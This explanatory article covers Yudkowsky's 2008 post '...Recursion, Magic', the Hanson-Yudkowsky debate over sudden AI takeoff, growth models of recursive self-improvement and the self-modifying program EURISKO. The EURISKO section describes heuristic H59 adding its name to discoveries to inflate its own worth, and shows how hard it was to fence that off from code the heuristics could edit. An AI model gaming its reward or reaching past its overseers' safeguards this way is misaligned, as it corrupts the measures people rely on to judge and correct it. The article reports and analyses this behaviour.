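# Yudkowsky's "...Recursion, Magic" (2008): two arguments for sudden gains in AI capability

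## What were Yudkowsky and Hanson arguing about in November 2008?

"...Recursion, Magic" is a blog post by the artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It was part of his late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. The post completes a list of five reasons to expect abrupt gains in AI capability. The debate ran on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, to which Yudkowsky also contributed, according to Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

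*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and many of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's comments on them. When the book came out, Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky was a research fellow at its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Hanson had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but here he argued mostly from the economics of growth. Yudkowsky argued from his own ideas about optimisation, meaning any process that searches a large space of possible designs and finds the rare good ones.

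Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. On 18 November, Hanson wrote that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They called such an event FOOM, in which an AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world before others can respond.

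Yudkowsky credited the idea to I. J. Good, who had suggested that a smart mind could make itself smarter still and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Hanson, wanting something definite to criticise, wrote out the argument as he understood it. In his version, a machine can rewrite all of its own source code, while people can barely alter their own brains, and the smarter the machine gets, the faster it improves. A system that grows faster eventually wins however far behind it starts, so with a large enough advantage one computer might go from less than human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. In Yudkowsky's own version, which he admitted to writing in a rush, an AI that puts much of its thinking into improving itself will follow a curve that is either flat, if it is below a certain threshold, or FOOM, if it is above it.

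### Hanson's history of growth

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum earlier that year, Hanson argued that human economies have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for very long stretches. He thought the rate had changed only twice, with the arrival of farming and then of industry.

| Era | Time to double | Doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
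| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60-fold |

Fire, writing and computers each arrived during an era without changing its growth rate. Hanson attributed this to diminishing returns. Making one part of a system much better usually makes the whole only slightly better, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made. If the number of doublings per era is a guide, another change in growth rate already looks due. Hanson expected the economy to double every week to a month after that change. Dividing fifteen years by 60 and by 250 gives a slower range, from three months to about three weeks. In a later restatement, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes in order to dispute, Hanson has the economy doubling "every few months or faster" after a transition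 of roughly a decade, which fits the ratios better.

To speed up everything at once, an innovation would have to relieve a shortage that affects the whole economy. Hanson's candidate was human labour, which earns about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. He thought the most likely way to replace it was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain finely enough to record every part of every neuron, modelling how each part turns input into output, and running the result on a computer. Training one emulated worker and copying it many times would cost far less than raising and educating people.

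So Hanson too was forecasting an enormous acceleration, but he doubted that a single project could keep the gains to itself. In a post of 22 November, he imagined a race to build the first emulations and could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. He expected most of the later cost savings to come from many small improvements, and he thought the revenue from selling early would be hard to resist. He thought the winner might make trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

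Hanson's reason was that innovations leak to others. The first living things left non-living matter behind, and early humans left chimpanzees behind, because there was almost no way to copy their advantages. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could talk to them, imitate them and trade with them. Hanson asked what would stop future innovations from spreading as farming and industry had.

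Yudkowsky replied that people cannot simply adopt an improved brain algorithm, so improvements to an AI's mind would do little for the humans around it. He thought this would be true even if an economy of AIs sharing such improvements developed, which he considered unlikely. Hanson asked why, in a world with several AIs, one machine's discoveries would not soon reach the others. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts during the debate, argued that the first project with affordable emulations could run millions of copies of its own best engineers and set them to making emulations cheaper. Hanson answered that this labor would not be cheap, because each emulation used in-house would cost its owner the rent outsiders would have paid for it. Shulman thought this overlooked the value of being, for a while, the only firm that knew how to make emulations.

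Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about method. Yudkowsky distrusted extending a trend past a change in whatever had produced it. Human engineers, whose neurons all ran at the same speed, had produced the steady progress in computer chips, so he argued that no one could use that record to predict what would happen once engineers thought a million times faster. Hanson answered that economists had tested their concepts for decades on many kinds of growth, while Yudkowsky's concepts had not been tested in this way. Neither had much evidence. Hanson's series contains only two well-documented changes of pace, and he put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky conceded that his own approach supported only loose, qualitative predictions.

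### The UberTool question

Hanson had opened the exchange on 12 November with a thought experiment. Some tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, so that A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a time, but such bursts usually run out. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had lasted long enough, and done enough, to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

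He then imagined a company, UberTool Corp, that has found a promising set of tools that it plans to push through such a burst. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, waiting until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve quickly by helping to improve one another. He then led a skilled team that worked on this plan for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that his group might take over the world, but Hanson thought it had about as good a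 start as any UberTool could have.

Hanson (2008) recounted in *Friendly Teams* that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, having displaced almost nothing. Its tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much. He argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. These usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and no small team can replace that community. If this makes the UberTool plan implausible, he asked, why should anyone believe the same story about a small team of AI minds?

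This is one case, and Hanson gave no measure of how productive the team was. Its use to him was to move the burden of proof: whoever expects an AI project to pull away from the world has to name something it would have that Engelbart lacked. (Yudkowsky's answer, in brief, was that a mouse does nothing for the hidden mental work of inventing better tools.)

### Cascades, cycles and insight

Yudkowsky began his list of "sources of discontinuity" on 24 November, with three in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). In this debate, a discontinuity is a gain in capability so large or fast compared with the earlier trend that it looks like a jump, even if each step is small. The process producing the gain doesn't have to speed up. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and still share about 95% of their genetic material, by Yudkowsky's figure, yet the gap in what they can do is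 vast. He saw no need to suppose that natural selection had been any stronger on our ancestors. In his account, the selection pressure stayed constant, and each improvement happened to put another within reach.

In a **cascade**, one development makes a different one possible, which makes another possible. Yudkowsky's historical example was settled farming, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. Farm surpluses also fed cities, where people could spend their lives on one subject. He doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much accumulated thought, and gave more weight to writing and specialists than to population. Hanson replied in the comments that growth had sped up by two orders of magnitude around the time of farming and that writing was an implausible main cause. He found specialisation more plausible, though still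 hard to see as the main cause. Yudkowsky acknowledged that predicting what will cascade looks very difficult.

A **cycle** is a repeatable process whose output feeds back in as its input. Yudkowsky's example shows that a cycle doesn't always produce smooth change. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi tested a pile of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some of them escape, and others split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that cause another to split. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers of the pile.

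With all fifty-seven layers in place, Fermi ordered the last control rod out a little at a time. After each step the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept rising. The factor k had reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the pile run for twenty-eight minutes, so the number doubled fourteen times and grew about 16,000-fold.

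Yudkowsky compared this with a pile at 0.9994. The two values differ by little more than a tenth of one per cent, but after n rounds of splitting the neutron population has changed by a factor of kⁿ, and the small difference compounds:

- At k = 0.9994, a thousand rounds cut the population to about 55% of its starting size. One splitting atom sets off a chain of about 1,667 splittings, counting itself (1 divided by 1 − k), and then the chain dies out.
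- At k = 1.0006, a thousand rounds raise the population to about 182%. It doubles roughly every 1,156 rounds and goes on doubling until something stops it.

Someone who reasoned that fifty-seven layers ought to behave much like fifty-six would have been badly wrong.

For AI, k is the average amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. Yudkowsky called the analogy with a nuclear chain reaction inexact. A program cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each gain has to be a new invention, and growth would be lumpier than in a chain reaction, where neutrons repeat the same event. There is also no common unit for counting discoveries. He had written that economists, as far as he knew, did not study where discoveries come from, but he retracted this after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to research on "endogenous growth", which covers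 that question.

The third source, **insight**, is abstract knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. Calculus, for example, lets people answer a huge range of questions that would otherwise each need separate work. Insights often cascade, but they do not quite cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's steps and get a second calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky expected programmers with insights into intelligence to gain sudden advantages over those without, and expected an AI's own progress to jump when it became able to do AI theory. Hanson agreed that insights matter but thought their scope, like that of Engelbart's tools, probably follows a power law, with a few broad insights and many narrow ones.

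In the first comment under the post, a reader whom others called Tyrrell complained that the pile did not address the disagreement. It showed that a cycle can produce a sudden change, which Hanson had never denied, but it did not show where Hanson's forecast went wrong. Tyrrell added that if anyone in the debate resembled Fermi, it was Hanson, who had drawn a prediction from a body of theory. Other readers objected that Fermi had described a precise mechanism and could check his numbers, while Hanson was drawing a rough line through a handful of historical events. One of them still granted that Yudkowsky had produced no model that would put numbers on his own prediction. Tyrrell's main point holds, because nobody in the debate could calculate k for an AI, as Fermi could for the pile before he moved the rod.

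### The post of 25 November

"...Recursion, Magic" appeared the next day, 25 November 2008, and continues the same list, as the dots in the two titles indicate. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint it as chapter 22, separated from the first half by a post of Hanson's on the economics of emulations. The fourth item, recursion, is improvement of the process that produces improvements, so that progress speeds up later progress. Yudkowsky tests this idea against EURISKO, a self-modifying program of the 1980s. The fifth, magic, covers capabilities that a less capable mind or an earlier age could not have foreseen, as the Victorians did not foresee nanotechnology.

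## What is recursion, and how does it differ from ordinary growth?

A compiler translates the code that people write into machine code that a computer can run. An optimising compiler also makes the translated program faster. Since a compiler is a program, someone could run an optimising compiler on its own code, then run the faster compiler on that code again, and so on. Yudkowsky begins his account of recursion with this idea and explains why it does not work.

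An optimising compiler must not change the output a program gives for any input. A compiler that has optimised itself therefore makes the same changes as before, only faster, and running it on itself again produces nothing new. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for a compiler with so many possible speed-ups to search through that it always runs out of time. A faster version would search further and find more of them. In the example that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, the first run makes the compiler 20% faster. Yudkowsky assumes, unrealistically as he says, that more searching brings proportionally more speed. The second run then brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the total never passes 25%.

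The rule behind these figures is x(n+1) = g(1 + x(n)). Here x(n) is the total gain after n runs, and g is the gain that the original compiler finds, in this case 0.2. A compiler that is 20% faster does 1.2 times as much searching, so it finds 1.2 × 20% = 24%. The first run adds 20 percentage points, those 20 lead to another 4, and those 4 lead to another 0.8. Each addition is a fifth of the one before, so k, the multiplication factor, is also 0.2. The long-run result depends on g:

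- Below 1, the total approaches g/(1 − g). That is 25% when g is 0.2, 100% when g is 0.5, and 900% when g is 0.9.
- At exactly 1, every run adds another 100 percentage points, so the total grows in a straight line without end.
- Above 1, each addition is larger than the last. When g is 1.1, the runs add 110 points, then 121, then 133.1, and the total grows exponentially.

The compiler stalls because each run starts from the same source code, so only the extra searching finds anything new. If every run could find another 20% gain, the total gain would be 20%, then 44%, then 72.8%.

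A k above 1 means growth without limit, but it does not fix the speed of that growth, because a round might take a second or a year. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) returns to Fermi's nuclear pile to illustrate this. About 0.6% of the pile's neutrons came late, from the decay of fragments of split atoms. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, and it took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

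### The causal tree and the computer mouse

Hanson had asked why Engelbart's team, with its tools for improving tools, never got far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answers with five levels, which he calls a causal tree.

| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Evolution, which produced the wiring patterns and growth rules of the human brain |
| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms, which people use without being able to observe them |
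| Metaknowledge | Skills for gaining knowledge, such as the practice of science |
| Knowledge | Facts, such as how gravity works or how much weight steel can support |
| Object | Particular problems, such as building a bridge |

Changes nearer the top have larger effects, because they pass down through everything below. For example, a better way of doing science improves what engineers know about all bridges, which helps more than a better design for one bridge does. A computer mouse helps people with their work but doesn't change the brain's algorithms, which is why Yudkowsky said it "isn't recursive enough". He asked readers to imagine that each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, giving him more intelligence to put into his next invention.

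The next day Yudkowsky added some figures. Engelbart had praised how much easier it was to edit text by cutting and pasting on a computer than by using a typewriter. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the mental work of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20% would really be 2%, because the software doesn't help with the hidden work of thinking up good sentences and arguments.

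A small team also gets most of its progress from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its total progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile in which only 1% of the uranium could take part in the chain reaction. Under the compiler rule, reinvestment raises a first gain of 2% to at most about 2.04%, and one of 0.5% to about 0.503%. Yudkowsky did not measure any of these quantities, and he admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart.

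Yudkowsky concluded that a project can pull ahead only if it takes over most of the work that drives its own progress. Engelbart relied on chip makers and power companies and could not improve what they sold him. An AI that could do the intellectual work of all those outside engineers would not be limited in the same way. In a later post, Yudkowsky recognised that such independence comes in degrees. A tiny factory might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need to buy one last expensive chip. Several countries could approach full self-replication together, without any gaining a sudden military advantage.

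### Hanson's objections

In the comments on the original post, Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's figure of 10% for the advantage of using a computer. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with 1950s tools, even at making better computer tools.

Hanson also asked why only changes to our mental architecture should count as recursive. Many important innovations let people deliberately change more things, and each addition gives them new ways to improve everything else. If all these innovations are recursive, then recursion is common, yet changes in the growth rate have been very rare.

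Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was "reinvestable improvement", the part of a gain that goes into tools for making still better tools. He agreed that computers help enormously with some problems, such as complicated integrals, but he did not think office work feeds back in this way. Programmers do use programming languages to write better ones. But some still preferred Emacs, a text editor that can be used without a mouse, and he doubted that computer science would be terribly far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

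This explains how a large gain in ordinary output can occur with a small k. But Hanson had asked specifically about making better computer tools, which is reinvestment, and Yudkowsky could only guess about that. His answer also doesn't resolve the complaint about the word "recursion", since a farm surplus that feeds toolmakers and a better scientific method can also be reinvested. The causal tree does give a reason to single out changes to the mind, because neither farming nor science changed the brain's algorithms. An AI rewriting its own algorithms would therefore be a new kind of case, but this doesn't show that k would be above 1.

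### Yudkowsky's equations

Yudkowsky tried to define recursion in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post of 5 December 2008. He imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. Persuaded of the power of compound interest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but spends the $500 as well. His total earnings after t years rise from $100,000t to $100,500t, which is still linear growth. To get compound growth, he has to reinvest the interest, and the interest on that interest. Yudkowsky's test is to imagine that the friend receives an unexpected $10,000. The windfall raises his future earning rate if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, but makes no lasting difference if he buys one $100 bond a year whatever happens.

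In mathematical terms, ordinary growth is y = F(t), where y is the amount accumulated and t is time. Something in the background pushes y along, and y has no influence on its own progress. Adding recursion means replacing this with dy/dt = F(y), where dy/dt is the rate at which y grows. The rate now depends on how much there already is. The same F can give very different curves in the two versions. In this table, y starts at 1 in the recursive version:

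| F | Ordinary growth | Recursive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | √t | (1 + t/2)² |
| Linear | t | eᵗ |
| Square | t² | 1/(1 − t), infinite at t = 1 |
| Exponential | eᵗ | −ln(1/e − t), infinite at t ≈ 0.37 |

The linear case is compound interest. If dy/dt = Ay, then y grows in proportion to e^(At). If Yudkowsky's friend put $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, A would be 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the money would double about every 17 years.

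For the exponential case, Yudkowsky used Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every couple of years, which he took as a doubling of computer speed every eighteen months. If the engineers who design the chips are emulations running on those same chips, and progress depends on how much time the engineers experience, the first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of work take nine months, and the next take four and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into thirty-six months. In the continuous version, dy/dt = e^y, where y is the time the engineers have experienced. Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt, and integrating gives y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, so y goes to infinity as t approaches C.

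Yudkowsky noted that physical limits rule out the infinity. He imagined chip designers hitting a barrier in 2020 that took ten years of work to overcome. Computer speed would stay flat during that work, but engineers already running at a thousand times human speed would finish it in less than four days of ordinary time. If chips reached a final ceiling, the engineers would go on working at a constant speed. Speed would therefore climb steeply and level off at the ceiling instead of becoming infinite. Yudkowsky did not think the scenario realistic. He also thought it left out the interesting part, because it made minds faster without making them smarter, and a chimpanzee cannot do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five.

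Yudkowsky contrasted these emulated engineers with the human engineers at the chip maker Intel, who only use computers. Chips from six doublings ahead would raise the emulations' growth rate 64-fold. He guessed that computers from ten years ahead might let Intel's staff achieve a doubling in seventeen months instead of eighteen. A reader named Jed, who had worked at Intel, disagreed because chip designers depended on physical simulations. He estimated that such computers would let them finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He expected much less effect on manufacturing methods, which require many physical experiments. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on simulations. If Jed was right, an ordinary industry already had a strong feedback loop, much as Hanson had been arguing, and slow experiments may have prevented runaway growth.

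Yudkowsky also made a mathematical mistake in the comments. He wrote that with "sublinear returns", where F rises less than in proportion to y, the recursive version would be slower than the original. The square root is a counterexample. If dy/dt = √y and y starts at 1, then y = (1 + t/2)². When t is 100, this is 2,601, while the original version, √t, is only 10. The claim fails because Yudkowsky's substitution turns an amount into a rate. If the rate starts above zero and never falls, y grows at least linearly and eventually overtakes √t. His logarithm example fails in the same way if y starts above 1. Sublinear returns do slow growth in percentage terms. In the square-root case, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

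The slip matters because Yudkowsky argued elsewhere in the debate that a recursive process should either flatten out or blow up, with only a very narrow range of outcomes in between. But if F(y) is y raised to any power between 0 and 1, growth continues forever without doing either.

Hanson's more basic complaint, printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky, was that the definition of recursion kept shifting. If "recursive" meant accelerating growth, engineers working on ways to speed themselves up might not qualify. If it meant a loop of factors that each help the next, the loop might not accelerate, and Hanson knew of some that did not. He also called the model "extremely stark" because it left out the usual parts of even the simplest standard growth models.

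Yudkowsky answered that recursion was instead the change from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). Hanson asked how Engelbart could then be "not recursive enough", since a system either has this change or does not. Yudkowsky said that Engelbart lacked a strong, sustained recursion, and compared him to someone who buys bonds that pay very little interest. Hanson still saw no general way to tell a tremendous influence from a small one.

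The bond example does have a measure of strength, A, which is the share reinvested multiplied by the return. But in dy/dt = Ay, any A above zero gives exponential growth, so there is no sharp threshold like the one at k = 1. A small A means a long doubling time. Whether an AI would grow faster than the rest of the world then depends on how large A is compared with the growth rate elsewhere, and on whether the returns hold up as y rises. Yudkowsky takes the returns as given, so his equations can't be used to determine either.

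### From recursion to returns

In 2013 Yudkowsky made the returns themselves the subject. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks how much extra thinking ability an AI gets back when it invests its thinking in better algorithms or more computing power. Yudkowsky sketched three possible answers:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain needs exponentially more work, so an amount of work w returns only log(w). Feeding that back gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly any larger. If w is 1,000, the natural logarithm gives 6.908, then 6.915, and all later rounds together add less than 0.00001.
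- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AIs gradually take over more of the world's thinking, and the whole economy speeds up. No single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short rounds).** An AI can improve its own software, or buy or steal more computing power, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

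Yudkowsky's evidence for the explosion was that human evolution had not needed exponentially more selection to produce each large gain in intelligence, though he called his summary of that history "incredibly oversimplified". He did not calculate k. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it assumed, so that people could test the curves against history.

Recent models come closer to what Hanson wanted. Many build on the work of the economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation for the growth of technology, A, is dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β). L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above zero because ideas get harder to find, so with a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

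Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI changes this result. A now stands for how efficiently AI researchers use computing power, and C for the amount of computing power they have, so the supply of research labour is C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation raises the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and A goes to infinity in finite time, even with C fixed. For this to happen, the extra researchers must speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it. The model covers only AI that comes to need less computing power to run. Like Yudkowsky's example of the emulated engineers, it leaves out AI that gets smarter.

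Ord also shows that the time taken by each round of improvement matters more than these equations suggest. In differential equations, feedback is instantaneous, but training a new AI system takes months. If rounds have a fixed minimum length, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total cannot reach infinity by any date. The total can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink quickly enough to fit endlessly many into a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would all fit into two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, would eventually exceed any length of time. Ord expects a minimum in practice. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. He warns that this could still be dangerous, since even a steady tenfold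 speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

Computing power sets another limit, because AI systems doing research need it both to operate and to run experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that if AI systems matched human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's present computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies employ thousands. But these automated researchers would all have to share the same computers for experiments, and a shortage of training data or a few hard-to-automate tasks could also limit their progress.

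How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In its main model, research labour and computing power are good substitutes, so AI progress could accelerate without much more computing power. An alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Its estimate of substitutability is about zero, which means that extra researchers are of little use without extra computers. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether small experiments can reliably show what will work at full scale. Both estimates rely on only four firms and on imperfect measures of wages and research computing.

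*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers what happens when computing power stays fixed. It separates efficiency, the research output AI gets from each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Improving efficiency alone eventually fails because the tasks AI cannot do limit overall progress. If people still had to do a tenth of a project by hand, even infinitely fast AI could speed it up at most tenfold. Improving capability alone fails because the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. The limit on efficiency is close to Yudkowsky's point about Engelbart's mouse, that a large gain on a small part of the work does little for the whole.

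Economists have not yet measured the quantities that would decide between these outcomes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two tasks for future work, estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and measuring the returns to research when growth is not steady. It suggests surveys and field experiments inside the leading AI companies to get better figures.

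## What do EURISKO and later self-improving programs show?

Yudkowsky's main evidence about recursion in *...Recursion, Magic* is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s. EURISKO guided its search with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could rewrite them, including the ones it used for rewriting. It won a war-game championship without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and he called it "more recursive" than humans or natural selection.

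Yet EURISKO "ran out of steam" because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. In terms of Fermi's pile, k was too low. Yudkowsky attributed this to EURISKO's lack of abstract knowledge, or insight. It changed itself either blindly, as mutation does, or by following simple fixed procedures. Lenat's paper supports much of this, but also shows how much of the work Lenat did himself.

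### From AM to EURISKO

EURISKO grew out of an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, recounts that Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics for combining and judging them. AM used these to discover the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that the heuristics, which he had written for sets, did not suit arithmetic. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also attribute AM's limit to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

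The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that this took years. At first, each heuristic consisted of a condition and an action, both written as large blocks of code, many over a page long. Small changes to these blocks almost always produced useless rules. The program could improve itself only after Lenat's group had gradually broken the blocks into many short entries, each with its own label and purpose. The average entry shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same small changes began to produce good rules.

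### Designing a fleet

The war game was the Trillion Credit Squadron version of Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship involves about 50 choices. With ten options for each choice, that makes 10⁵⁰ possible ships, far too many to test one by one. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, such as types of weapon and damage, and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then repeated a loop:

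1. It altered a fleet's design and threw out any version that broke the rules of the game.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote several general rules, any one of which would have favoured the winning design.
4. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.
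5. It used the rules that came through to narrow down the next round of alterations.

Energy guns, for example, started with a worth of 500 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be safe from them, and their worth fell to 100. One of the broadest rules to emerge was that the best choice is usually almost extreme. Lenat's fleet at the 1981 United States championship had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships while destroying 19 of the opponent's 20. Most opponents resigned within minutes.

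The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. Lenat won again, this time mostly with fast ships that had no armour. He reported that most of the program's general heuristics about the game were still valid, so some of what it had learned carried over to a new problem. According to Johnson, the organisers then warned that they would end the tournaments if Lenat won a third time.

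Yudkowsky jokingly calls EURISKO "world champion", but its title was national. The program had found loopholes in the rules, and Lenat did not think it had learned much about naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum post, suggests that the victory reveals more about the game than about EURISKO, because any program that simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. This is plausible, since the fleets' designs decided most battles. The failure of the game designers' own computer model, which recommended about twenty giant ships, does not answer this objection, because the model used linear programming and did not learn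 from simulated battles.

### How closed was the loop?

EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours of computing time on Traveller. After about every twelve hours of running, Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and the program, and thought that neither could have won alone. The program produced all the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some of them and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

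This division was Lenat's impression, and it cannot be turned into a value of k without a count of how many useful rules each useful new rule led to. Lenat's paper does report that in about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

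EURISKO could also alter more than its heuristics, though with less success. Lenat stored its control code, which decides what to work on next, in a form the program could edit, but its edits always caused bugs. Elsewhere in its code, EURISKO tried swapping two tests for equality, one faster and one more general. Most of these changes were useless or harmful, but a few helped.

A heuristic called H59 caused a different problem. It quickly reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum, and Lenat's group could not see why. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the heuristics could access all of the program's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small section of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

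Even so, EURISKO's recursion was real. In one case it loosened a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions, and the new version was useless. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tested them and permanently kept two, which improved its method of making heuristics. People cannot edit their own brains like this, and this is the part of Yudkowsky's comparison that holds.

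Yudkowsky also claims that EURISKO was a more closed cycle than anything before it, which is much harder to defend. The program could not usefully change its control code, Lenat locked another part, and he weeded out bad rules throughout. Yudkowsky mentions the weeding but leaves it out of the comparison. Natural selection needs nobody to remove its failures, and it has also changed the machinery of mutation and inheritance on which it depends. EURISKO had unusually direct access to some of its own rules, but these were only a small part of the process that improved it. Its failure to take off is therefore weak evidence about an AI that could carry out that whole process itself.

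Other researchers could not examine EURISKO for decades, because Lenat never released the code and said he had kept no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding both programs in November 2023 in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files. A password had protected Lenat's files until his death that year. The user seveno4 has since published instructions, in *EURISKO*, for running the program almost unchanged in a revived version of its original programming environment.

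This shows that the surviving code works, but it does not explain why EURISKO stalled. To find out, someone could run the program for hundreds of hours without Lenat removing unwanted rules, and record whether useful rules kept leading to more useful rules.

### Missing insight or missing knowledge?

EURISKO ran out of things to try in Traveller during one run, but Lenat's 1983 paper does not describe a general stall and ends with plans for more work, especially on circuit design. Lenat's explanation of what was missing came with his next project, Cyc, which he began in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argue that learning programs fail to scale up because they know too little about the world. People learn something new by connecting it to similar things they already know, so the more they know, the more they can learn. A doctor who is stuck might try to contain an infection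 as a general would contain an invasion, but a program that knows only a few hundred things has few such analogies to draw on.

Cyc was meant to supply that knowledge. Lenat's staff would write a million statements of common sense by hand, enough for the system to begin learning from ordinary text. Lenat (1995) called this priming the pump. The plan is also a theory of recursion, in which k rises with knowledge and learning sustains itself once the system knows enough.

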